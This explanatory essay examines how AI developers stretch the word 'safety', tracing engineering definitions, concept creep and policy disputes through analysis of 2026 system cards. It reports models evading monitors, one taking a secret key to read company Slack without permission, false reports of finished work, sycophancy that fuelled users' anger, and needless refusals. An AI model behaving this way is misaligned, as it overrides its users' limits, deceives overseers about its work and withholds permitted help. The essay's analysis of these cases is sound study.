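# How widely AI companies use the word "safety", and when it stops telling us anything

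## What "safety" means in engineering and in AI research

In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use the word for a much wider range of work, from research meant to keep future systems from causing a catastrophe to changes that make a chatbot more accurate or more pleasant to talk to. Readers of a company's announcement cannot always tell which kind of work "safety" refers to. The word already had a fairly settled meaning in other industries before anyone applied it to chatbots, so the newer uses can be compared with it.

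### The engineering definition

Worry about industrial accidents is more than a century old, but defined methods for engineering safety mostly date from after the Second World War. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2003) traces them to nuclear power, civil aviation, the chemical industry and the American missile programmes, which each had different problems to solve. The missile programmes changed thinking about safety the most. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and the usual explanation was pilot error, which could not explain missile accidents because missiles had no pilots. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests. In another silo accident, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile and had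 not considered that a crew might need to lower one. In 1962 the Air Force published its first specification for "system safety", the practice of looking for hazards (states of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions) while a design is still on paper.

The wording of the definition has hardly changed in forty years. Two international standards bodies defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" (ISO/IEC, 1990), a phrase they took from a 1986 guide. Their later guide for people who draft standards, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and notes that tolerable and acceptable mean the same thing. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses this definition as a baseline for studying how the word has changed in AI, and splits the definition into a part about risk and a part about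 harm.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood depends on who comes near the hazard, whether the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. A bottle of poison can do as much harm in a locked store as on a kitchen shelf, but far fewer people come near it in the store. Since no product is free of risk, somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, borrow the term "trans-scientific" for such decisions, because engineers can inform them but they also depend on moral and political questions. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adds that we must ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. A bare statement that a product is safe does not specify how likely or severe the harm is, or who finds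 the risk acceptable and why.

The second part of the definition limits which harms count, and the standard list is damage to people's health, to property and to the environment. Fearnley and Habli include death, burns, broken bones and severe psychological injury such as trauma under health. Safety engineers traditionally saw unfair treatment or damage to democratic institutions as side issues, if they considered them at all. The list has widened slightly. ISO and IEC wrote "physical injury" in their 1999 definition of harm and dropped "physical" in 2014, though the older wording remains in the entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, part of the IEC's online dictionary. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes pressure from governments and researchers to go further for AI. Psychologists call this kind of gradual widening "concept creep".

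Not all engineers accept the standard list. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, and she includes the loss of equipment, money, information or a mission. By that definition, an unmanned spacecraft crashing on Mars is a safety failure even though no one is hurt. A company could fairly cite her to defend a broad use of "safety", but it would still have to show that the loss was major, since she is writing about accidents and not disappointing products.

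### A system in a given use

An engineer can work out how reliable a valve is by testing it on a bench, but not whether it is safe, because that depends on the plant around it. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert. The same gun fired in a crowded shopping mall is just as reliable but no longer safe.

The point applies especially to software. Leveson wrote in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM that software cannot catch fire or explode and can only send signals to something that can. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. She concludes that nobody can establish the safety of each component separately and then add up the results.

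Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, fit badly into this scheme. Habli points out that their developers present them as general-purpose and often deliberately avoid naming a definite use. Without one, it is hard to list the hazards, let alone estimate how likely they are. A safety judgement requires knowledge of both the model and the setting in which it is used. A hospital or bank that builds a service on such a model knows the setting, but it usually has too little access to the model and its training data to make the estimate itself.

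In engineering, safety depends on both how a product is designed and how people use it. ISO and IEC ask designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and to reduce risk first by changing the design, then by adding guards, and only then by giving users information. Some people nonetheless conclude that the whole idea of safe AI is confused. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares it to "laptop safety", arguing that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe and that everything depends on what its owner does with it. The same essay concedes that an airplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot. The laptop comparison is right that safety depends on use, but it understates the manufacturer's responsibility. A developer who can predict how people will misuse a chatbot should address that misuse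 before releasing it.

### Reliability and quality

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its specification requires, whether or not that is safe. People often confuse it with safety. Leveson told MIT News in *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that engineers "assume and are taught" that the two are the same.

Her white paper gives a good counterexample from a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox, and the program did as specified. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the program kept the flow low. The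 reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

No component failed in this accident, so more reliable parts would not have prevented it. The specification itself was unsafe, and the remedy was to make the water valve open before the catalyst valve. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in a similar way in 1999, though nobody knows for certain. Its landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, as expected. The programmers' colleagues had told them that this signal meant the craft had touched down, so they wrote software that shut off the descent engines on receiving it. The engines therefore probably stopped while the craft was still in the air.

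A system can also fail often and hurt nobody. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its failures leave it in a harmless state. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red whenever its circuit breaks. If the circuit is bad, the signal will be unreliable and delay trains every week, but the fault will not cause a collision. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often than a weak one, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

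Quality is a looser idea than reliability. Product quality work makes a product more accurate, useful or pleasant, and the product's maker has a commercial reason to do it anyway. ISO and IEC say it is important to distinguish the roles of quality and safety, but they allow that a standard may need quality requirements so that products consistently meet the safety requirements. A chatbot with a tedious prose style has a quality defect and no obvious hazard. Factual errors are harder to classify because the harm they do depends on how the chatbot is used. An error rate that would matter little in a pub quiz could injure someone who asks about the dose of a medicine. Accuracy can therefore be a safety matter, but a developer has to name the use and the injury to show that it is.

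In the 2014 guide, ISO and IEC also tell drafters to avoid "safety" and "safe" as descriptive adjectives where they "convey no useful extra information", partly because readers tend to take them as an assurance that there is no risk. ISO and IEC prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". The preferred terms describe what the product is meant to do, which a buyer can check.

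### "AI safety" and "trust and safety"

According to a note in Electropedia's entry *safety*, the word's meaning changes when it is combined with other words, partly in "product safety" and completely in "safety belt". AI companies adopted two existing compounds of this kind, which had developed separately.

The term "AI safety" became more common around 2015, largely among researchers who feared that AI systems more capable than people might escape human control. It was broad enough to include colleagues who simply wanted to keep self-driving cars from crashing. An influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues, dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might cover up a mess if it were rewarded for seeing none, or knock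 over a vase if it were told only to move a box across the room. These accidents are small, but the definition sets no limit on severity, so it also covers loss of control, in which a capable system pursues a goal that nobody wants and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Fearnley and Habli count loss of control as a later addition to the engineering meaning, although a disaster that killed people would be harm by any definition.

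This research also uses the terms capability and alignment, neither of which means the same as safety. Capability is what a model can do, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, though in looser use it means little more than making a model follow instructions well. A system can follow instructions and still be unsafe, as the computer in the English chemical plant did, and a model that obeys every user will help one who wants to poison somebody.

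"Trust and safety" comes from internet platforms. The auction site eBay was using the phrase around the turn of the century for its efforts against fraud between buyers and sellers, and other platforms adopted it for the departments that remove spam, harassment, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. Most of this work is content moderation, which means deciding what users may post and enforcing those decisions. The problem is usually a person who means to do harm. Habli's terms help distinguish this from AI safety research. He calls unintended harm an accident and malicious harm a security event, so much of trust and safety is closer to security, while a robot breaking a vase is an accident.

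A company that runs a chatbot needs both kinds of work, and outsiders often find it hard to tell them apart. Moderators who once checked what people posted now also have to consider what the model writes. If a user gets instructions for a weapon from the model, the user is abusing it, but the model's training is part of the cause. Putting all of this under one name, along with work on loss of control and factual errors, is convenient. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes "AI safety" as a "boundary object", a term loose enough for several communities to share without agreeing on a definition. Scholars have not agreed on one either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start by describing the field very broadly, as seeking to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause.

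The mixture is easiest to see in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The list of "safety challenges" in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 began with hallucinations (confident false statements) and also included hateful content, help with making weapons, and signs that a model might seek power for itself.

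## How the word widened, and when widening empties it

Political scientists faced the problem of overextended words long before AI companies did. The world had about 80 states in 1946 and was heading for 150 by 1970, and scholars who had developed their vocabulary by studying Western governments now wanted to compare governments everywhere. Most took the easy option of applying the old words to the new cases. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called this "conceptual stretching", and his account of what goes wrong applies to "safety" with little change.

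### Covering more by requiring less

A general word has an extension, the things it applies to, and an intension, the properties a thing needs for the word to apply. If we drop a property, more things qualify. Sartori takes an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser, who wanted a term for comparing how different societies run their public business. "Civil service" is useless for a society without a formal state. "Administration" works for more societies, though it still suggests a modern bureaucracy, and "staff" fits almost any political arrangement because it requires so little. Someone who moves from "civil service" to "staff" covers more societies and can say exactly which properties they dropped. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther.

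Scholars stretch a concept when they try to get the wider coverage without giving anything up, applying the word to new cases without saying which property no longer matters. Sartori's example is the word "group" in a theory that explained politics through the activity of groups. The theorists never said what a group was not, so anything could count as one. Researchers in the field fell back on their own concrete ideas of a group, and their findings then had little connection with the theory. A concept without limits, Sartori writes, "always applies by definition", so nobody learns anything by finding that it applies. He accepts that such words still work well as chapter headings.

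His rule is that a word may widen as long as it keeps at least one fairly precise property or, failing that, its users can say what it leaves out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's very broad definition of AI safety meets this rule. They argue openly for counting bias, misinformation and privacy as safety issues, which extends the term from the engineers' short list of harms to harm in general. That category is wide, but it still excludes plenty of work on a chatbot.

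### Milder harms and new kinds of harm

Words for harm tend to widen in two directions, a pattern the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016 and called concept creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. They later extended it to adults in workplaces, to shunning as well as intimidation, and to the internet. Haslam calls this horizontal creep, because the new cases differ in kind. The word also came to include acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone as powerful as the bully. This is vertical creep, in which the word extends to milder cases.

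A study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 found, for example, that "addiction" had become less closely associated with substances and more with behaviour such as gaming. But a concept that seems to have widened has not always done so. Haslam and a colleague found no general loosening of the criteria for mental disorders across editions of psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, though critics had long accused psychiatrists of loosening them with each edition. They pooled studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions, and found that a few diagnoses, including autism, had widened.

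Fearnley and Habli applied Haslam's scheme to safety in AI. They took the engineering definition as their baseline partly because AI researchers had borrowed many methods from safety engineering, industrial standards already use the definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means. They call it a dominant definition, not the only one.

They identify two horizontal additions. One is systemic injustice, meaning harm that social structures cause to whole groups, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, or the weakening of democratic institutions. The British government's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. The other is existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. They treat it as a new kind of harm because people who worry about it also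 worry that humanity will lose its autonomy and its ability to shape a worthwhile future, which engineers did not traditionally consider when assessing a machine.

How the word "safety" appears to have widened depends on which meaning you start from. For the researchers who made "AI safety" a common term, the original concern was loss of control, and discrimination by a bank's software was a later addition. Much of the later dispute over who had stretched the word arose because people started from different meanings.

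The vertical addition covers effects on emotional and mental wellbeing that are milder than the severe injury engineers already counted. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who would also test whether chatbots affect users' moods or encourage loneliness and dependence, and others who include offensive language in safety benchmarks because it affects wellbeing. They do not dismiss these effects as trivial. A remark that most people would shrug off can matter a good deal to someone already depressed, and a chatbot that adapts to each user may find that person's weak points.

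They attribute the creep mainly to technology. Older machines did a narrow job in a known place, which limited the harm they could do, whereas a language model converses with millions of people about anything. They add that political actors sometimes broaden a concept on purpose to make an issue look more serious. Their examples from governments, research institutes and papers show that the wider meanings exist, but not how common they are, and they cite no study of "safety" comparable to the psychologists' analysis of the 800,000 abstracts. In *AI safety*, Nerlich (2024) used a timeline from the news database Nexis and saw English-language coverage of the term rise sharply shortly after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The timeline shows how often journalists used the term, but not what they meant by it.

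Fearnley and Habli describe this widening without condemning it, and they see two benefits. A broader idea of safety encourages developers to look for more of the ways a system could hurt people, including how separate risks combine. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific setting. They reason that when "safety" could mean many things, whoever writes the case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit depends on someone demanding those details. A regulator reading a safety case can do so, but readers of a product announcement cannot, and for them a broad word may just make the claim vaguer.

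Among the drawbacks, they describe a field that has split into factions over which harms belong in it. The boundary matters to the people involved because it affects who gets funding and whose expertise counts. A broad definition also risks overloading safety teams, which cannot work on every social problem that software touches. Another risk is what others call safetywashing, in which a developer presents a general improvement as a safety advance. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless".

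But every addition on their list is still a harm. Discrimination deprives people of jobs and loans, and manipulative chatbots leave them anxious. Haslam's examples also involve harm, since even bullying in the widest sense means somebody treating somebody else badly, and Haslam and colleagues call harm the common ingredient of concept creep. Calling a model safer because it writes better summaries goes beyond both horizontal and vertical creep, because it drops harm, the one property that all the earlier widening had kept.

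People can widen "safety" to mean reliability without noticing. After the British government renamed its institute in 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that some experts think AI safety should ensure that models function reliably. The examples were a self-driving car that stops at red lights and a medical tool that correctly identifies symptoms. Both are convincing because a failure could kill someone. But "functioning reliably" would also cover a spreadsheet assistant that puts its totals in the right column.

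### The argument over breadth

The complaint that people were stretching the word "safety" became prominent in November 2023, when governments signed a joint declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2023), John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said the declaration's idea of safety included human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as well as threats to life and limb, or "pretty much all values under the sun". In *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (Science in Parliament, 2024), he called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns" and suspected that its value was mostly symbolic. Sartori had a similar objection to checklists that pass for classifications. A list can grow indefinitely and gives the reader no principle for deciding whether the next item belongs.

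Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, made a more practical case against widening the term. He was technology editor of the news site Semafor and wrote shortly after Google's Gemini model had drawn ridicule for depicting America's founding fathers as Black. He asked readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all of that well. He also feared that a political fight over the ethnicity of people in generated images would damage work on keeping biological weapons out of criminals' hands if both were called AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, told him that the two problems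 are different and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also focuses on extinction risks, preferred to name the particular concern, such as deepfakes.

The workplace comparison applies better to agencies than to words. The United States also has a Consumer Product Safety Commission and a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and the shared word confuses nobody because each name specifies where the danger lies. "AI safety" specifies only the technology, which may be used in a hiring office or a weapons laboratory. Albergotti's argument therefore supports adding a qualifier at least as much as reserving the word for catastrophes.

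Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti he had the history backwards. She said academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used a broad definition, and the British government was trying to narrow it. She is right that the work is old, but most of it went by other names. Albergotti reports that people who studied algorithmic bias had until recently considered their field separate.

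Her case for a broad definition does not depend on the history. In July 2023 she and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in the journal Science that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. In the passage reproduced on the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* page, they observe that big companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing products. If "safety" means only preventing future catastrophes, a company can do this and still claim to put safety first. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had also urged the government that year to adopt an expansive definition. Fearnley and Habli report that its list included accidents, deliberate misuse, the erosion of democratic institutions, and poor conditions for the workers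 who help build AI systems.

Lazar and Nelson call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar contrasts this with a narrow technical approach. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers have long worked this way, and the accidents Leveson studied support that claim. But looking at more causes is different from counting more harms. An engineer can trace a reactor leak to the company's management and still count only the leak as the harm. The engineering tradition gives good support for searching widely for causes, but rather less for treating every injustice as a safety failure.

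By then the two meanings appeared side by side in official texts. Tech Policy Press compared the White House's 2022 blueprint, where safety included protection from discrimination, with a Californian bill of 2024, SB 1047, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one text's standard for safety and fail the other's. Politicians also used the ambiguity deliberately. The British summit was about catastrophes, but the word was loose enough for Vice President Kamala Harris to raise other harms on the day it opened. She called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*) and asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not existential for the woman in them.

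### Two institutes drop the word

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There is mixed evidence that Britain dropped the word "safety" because it had become too broad, and little evidence that the US did so for that reason.

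Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said its work would not change. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias.

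Kyle's explanation, the closest any official came to blaming the word, implies that "safety" had led people to expect work on bias and speech that the institute was not there to do. That explanation fits badly with the institute's earlier list, which had included biased outputs and discrimination, and Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, recalled that societal risks had been part of its focus. The government had other motives too. It presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth, alongside an agreement with Anthropic, and only days earlier the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that growth should come before safety regulation. Critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, saw a turn from safety to national security. A name that had become too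 broad would explain why the government wanted a more precise one, but not why it chose "security".

In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security", and that the new centre would support American innovation. He did not complain that "safety" was vague. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift in priorities, from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition. The word "censorship" recalls Albergotti's warning that disputes over content would make the whole field a political target. But one press statement is not enough to show that this happened, and an administration opposed to regulation might have dropped the word "safety" even if people had used it narrowly.

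Both institutes still test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Kyle also left open the possibility that models could become dangerous themselves, not only through people misusing them. The British institute lost its work on bias, a newer part of what "safety" means, but kept its work on the most serious harms under another name.

### Signs that a label has lost its meaning

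Sartori wrote about scholars, but his test of whether a concept has limits also gives three practical signs that "safety" is no longer informative when AI companies use it.

One sign that "safety" has become empty is that it excludes no work. A developer that uses the word meaningfully can name a product improvement it made last year that had nothing to do with safety, such as making the model faster. If it can't, it is using "safety" to mean development. The meanings that Tasioulas and Albergotti attacked are extremely broad, but they aren't empty by this test. Albergotti described an umbrella term for nearly every potential downside of automation, which still excludes improvements that avert no downside.

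A label also loses its meaning if no result could count against it. Suppose a developer calls its new model safer because it refuses more requests, and a year later calls the next one safer because it refuses fewer. Both claims may be true, since the first model may have stopped explaining how to make poisons and the second may have stopped turning away people with ordinary medical questions. But if the developer would have called each model safer whether refusals rose or fell, we learn nothing about risk from the claim. To make the claim informative, the developer has to say before the test which harm it is measuring and what result would make it withdraw the claim.

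The remaining sign is that the label no longer helps readers tell one developer from another. Sartori judged a category by its "discriminating power", its ability to keep unlike things apart. If every company calls its models safe, a customer cannot use the word to choose between them. This sign is weak by itself, because a whole industry can meet a real standard. Every new car has brakes, but "has brakes" still means something because an inspector could find a car without them. When all AI developers call their models safe, we need to find out whether any of them could have failed to qualify.

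## Product work reported under the heading of safety

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about the safety of each major model. The September 2026 documents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 show what the companies currently count as safety. Most of the content concerns serious harm. Product quality work takes up less space than critics of the "safety" label might expect, but neither company separates it from the rest, and several results could reasonably count as either safety or product quality.

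### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a one-page summary in seven points, five of which concern severe misuse or loss of control. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own risk policy. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI describes new protections against this, better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), fewer attempts by the model to exceed its authority, and automatic monitoring for such attempts. But it also reports that Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over the written reasoning that the monitors read, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

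The other two points are mainly about harm to users and people around them. Astra makes fewer unauthorised transactions and loses less data when it operates a browser or office software. It is harder to hijack by prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email. It also responds more safely to users under 18 and in conversations where the danger is apparent only from context. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, the only item on the page that is plainly about performance.

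OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far longer and contains more product work, including chapters on health answers and hallucinations. Neither topic is among the seven points on the company's short list of what matters for safety. Hallucinations came first among the "safety challenges" in OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4, so the short list is narrower on this point than the 2023 one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 starts with tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. These tests cover help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. Cyber tests come next. Under "Safeguards and harmlessness", Anthropic then groups conversations about biological weapons with tests on illegal drugs, surveillance, influence operations,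 child safety, mental health, elections, political even-handedness and needless refusals. A part on "agentic safety" covers malicious requests and prompt injection when the model carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

The two companies' reports sort roughly as follows.

| Group | Astra overview | Added in the full Astra card | Opus 5.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse and loss of control | Cyberattacks, jailbreaks, exceeding authority, evading monitors | Unrequested contact between AI agents, sabotage of safety research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment |
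| Harm to users and others | Under-18s, unauthorised transactions, data loss, prompt injection | Self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders | Child safety, mental health, surveillance, prompt injection |
| Performance | Needless refusals | Factual errors, judgmental caveats | Needless refusals |
| Hard to place | Minor cases of exceeding authority | Health scores, false reports of finished work | Political even-handedness |

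OpenAI's card is organized by type of test, so readers can easily find the results on factual errors. But its chapters mix safety results with product work. The part on "safe completions" covers self-harm and violence, and also reports that Astra adds fewer "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", which is a matter of tone. Anthropic's "Safeguards and harmlessness" has a similar mix.

Both companies keep a good deal of product work out of what they report as safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has separate sections for performance and safety, and lists faster web pages and better game graphics under performance. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a news summary of the release, also separates clearer writing from the safeguards. The simplest test of whether a label is empty is whether it excludes any work the company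 was proud of, and both companies' cards pass. The cards also include results that count against the model. For example, when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

The word "alignment" covers more performance work than "safety" does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts, under alignment. The alignment chapter of the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has a heading for inappropriately uncooperative behaviour. The alignment assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts ignored constraints, invented inputs and false claims to have finished a task. Customers would complain about all of these behaviours, which fit the loose sense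 of alignment as following instructions well.

### Results that could go either way

A needless refusal looks like an ordinary product defect, and it drives customers away. But anyone testing for harmful answers also needs to know the refusal rate, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. OpenAI therefore plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports a "Pareto improvement", meaning that Astra improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. The refusal rate is a useful check on a safety result like this, but a developer that reports it alone is only describing how well its product works.

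Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing of Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Customers benefit from fewer blocks whether or not the risk has changed. The number of blocks would fall if the classifiers had become better at recognizing harmless requests, such as a biology student's, but also if they had become lax. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and the safety claim rests entirely on that statement.

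A refusal can occasionally injure someone, such as a person who has taken too many tablets and asks what to do. Such cases would barely affect an overall refusal rate, though a developer could test them separately. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal just before it reported that the model had become worse at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with this decline by changing the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and that it was working on the training. Both results appear together as findings on harmlessness, although the first is mostly about convenience and the second could involve a death.

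False reports of finished work are harder to classify. OpenAI tested Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task needed a search tool that was not working, and Sol failed to report this ten times as often. If a model tells a programmer that the software passed its tests but never ran them, the product is faulty. OpenAI counts the results as alignment because false reports make a model harder to supervise and may indicate a general habit of putting the task before everything else. That argument is reasonable for a model that can attack computer networks, but less convincing for one that only drafts invitations.

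OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' coding work shows how broad the category of safety is. The company replayed 54,218 tasks with Astra and used an automatic monitor to grade misaligned behaviour by severity. Astra received 34 serious flags, meaning those at the third level or above, against 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on the company's Slack without asking. The monitor also flagged 13.62% of tasks, or about 7,400, at the two lower levels, which is more than 200 minor flags for each serious one. OpenAI says that misaligned behaviour is usually minor, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success. It rightly used the serious flags in its safety overview and left the minor ones to the full card.

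Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility. But Apollo Research, an outside group that looked for deception and sabotage in Astra, found such suspicion so often that it gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it saw.

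OpenAI describes HealthBench, its set of medical test conversations, as measuring both performance and safety, but it combines the two in one score. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7, up from Sol's 60.5. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which took about 3.5 points off its raw score of 68.2. OpenAI is right to correct for length, but a fuller explanation can still raise the score without protecting any patient. We therefore can't tell from the total how much of the gain came from avoiding dangerous advice.

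In several of its tests, OpenAI counts an answer as "safe" if the company's safety policies allow it. This gives graders a rule they can apply, but the measure depends on what the company writes into its policies. If OpenAI banned a new kind of rudeness, for example, a model could score as safer by being more polite.

Anthropic's safeguards include one against copying its models. According to Help Net Security, this safeguard, called preserved thinking, stops outside developers from editing Claude's earlier context, which makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on Claude's outputs. There is a safety argument for this, because a copy might lack the original's protections. But Anthropic would still have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its product even if every copy were harmless.

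Even results that plainly belong under safety can be hard to interpret. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model had not reached the next threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have meant that it had.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The company filed the account under "Product" on its website, although much of it is about safety.

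ChatGPT's models get their manner partly from preference training, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

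The new version complimented people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update did well on most of the checks before launch. OpenAI's tests of general usefulness and behaviour "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested it by hand felt that something was slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to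 block a release. The company considered the experts' unease but launched the update because the test and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior, so it changed the standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. In a passage of its explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

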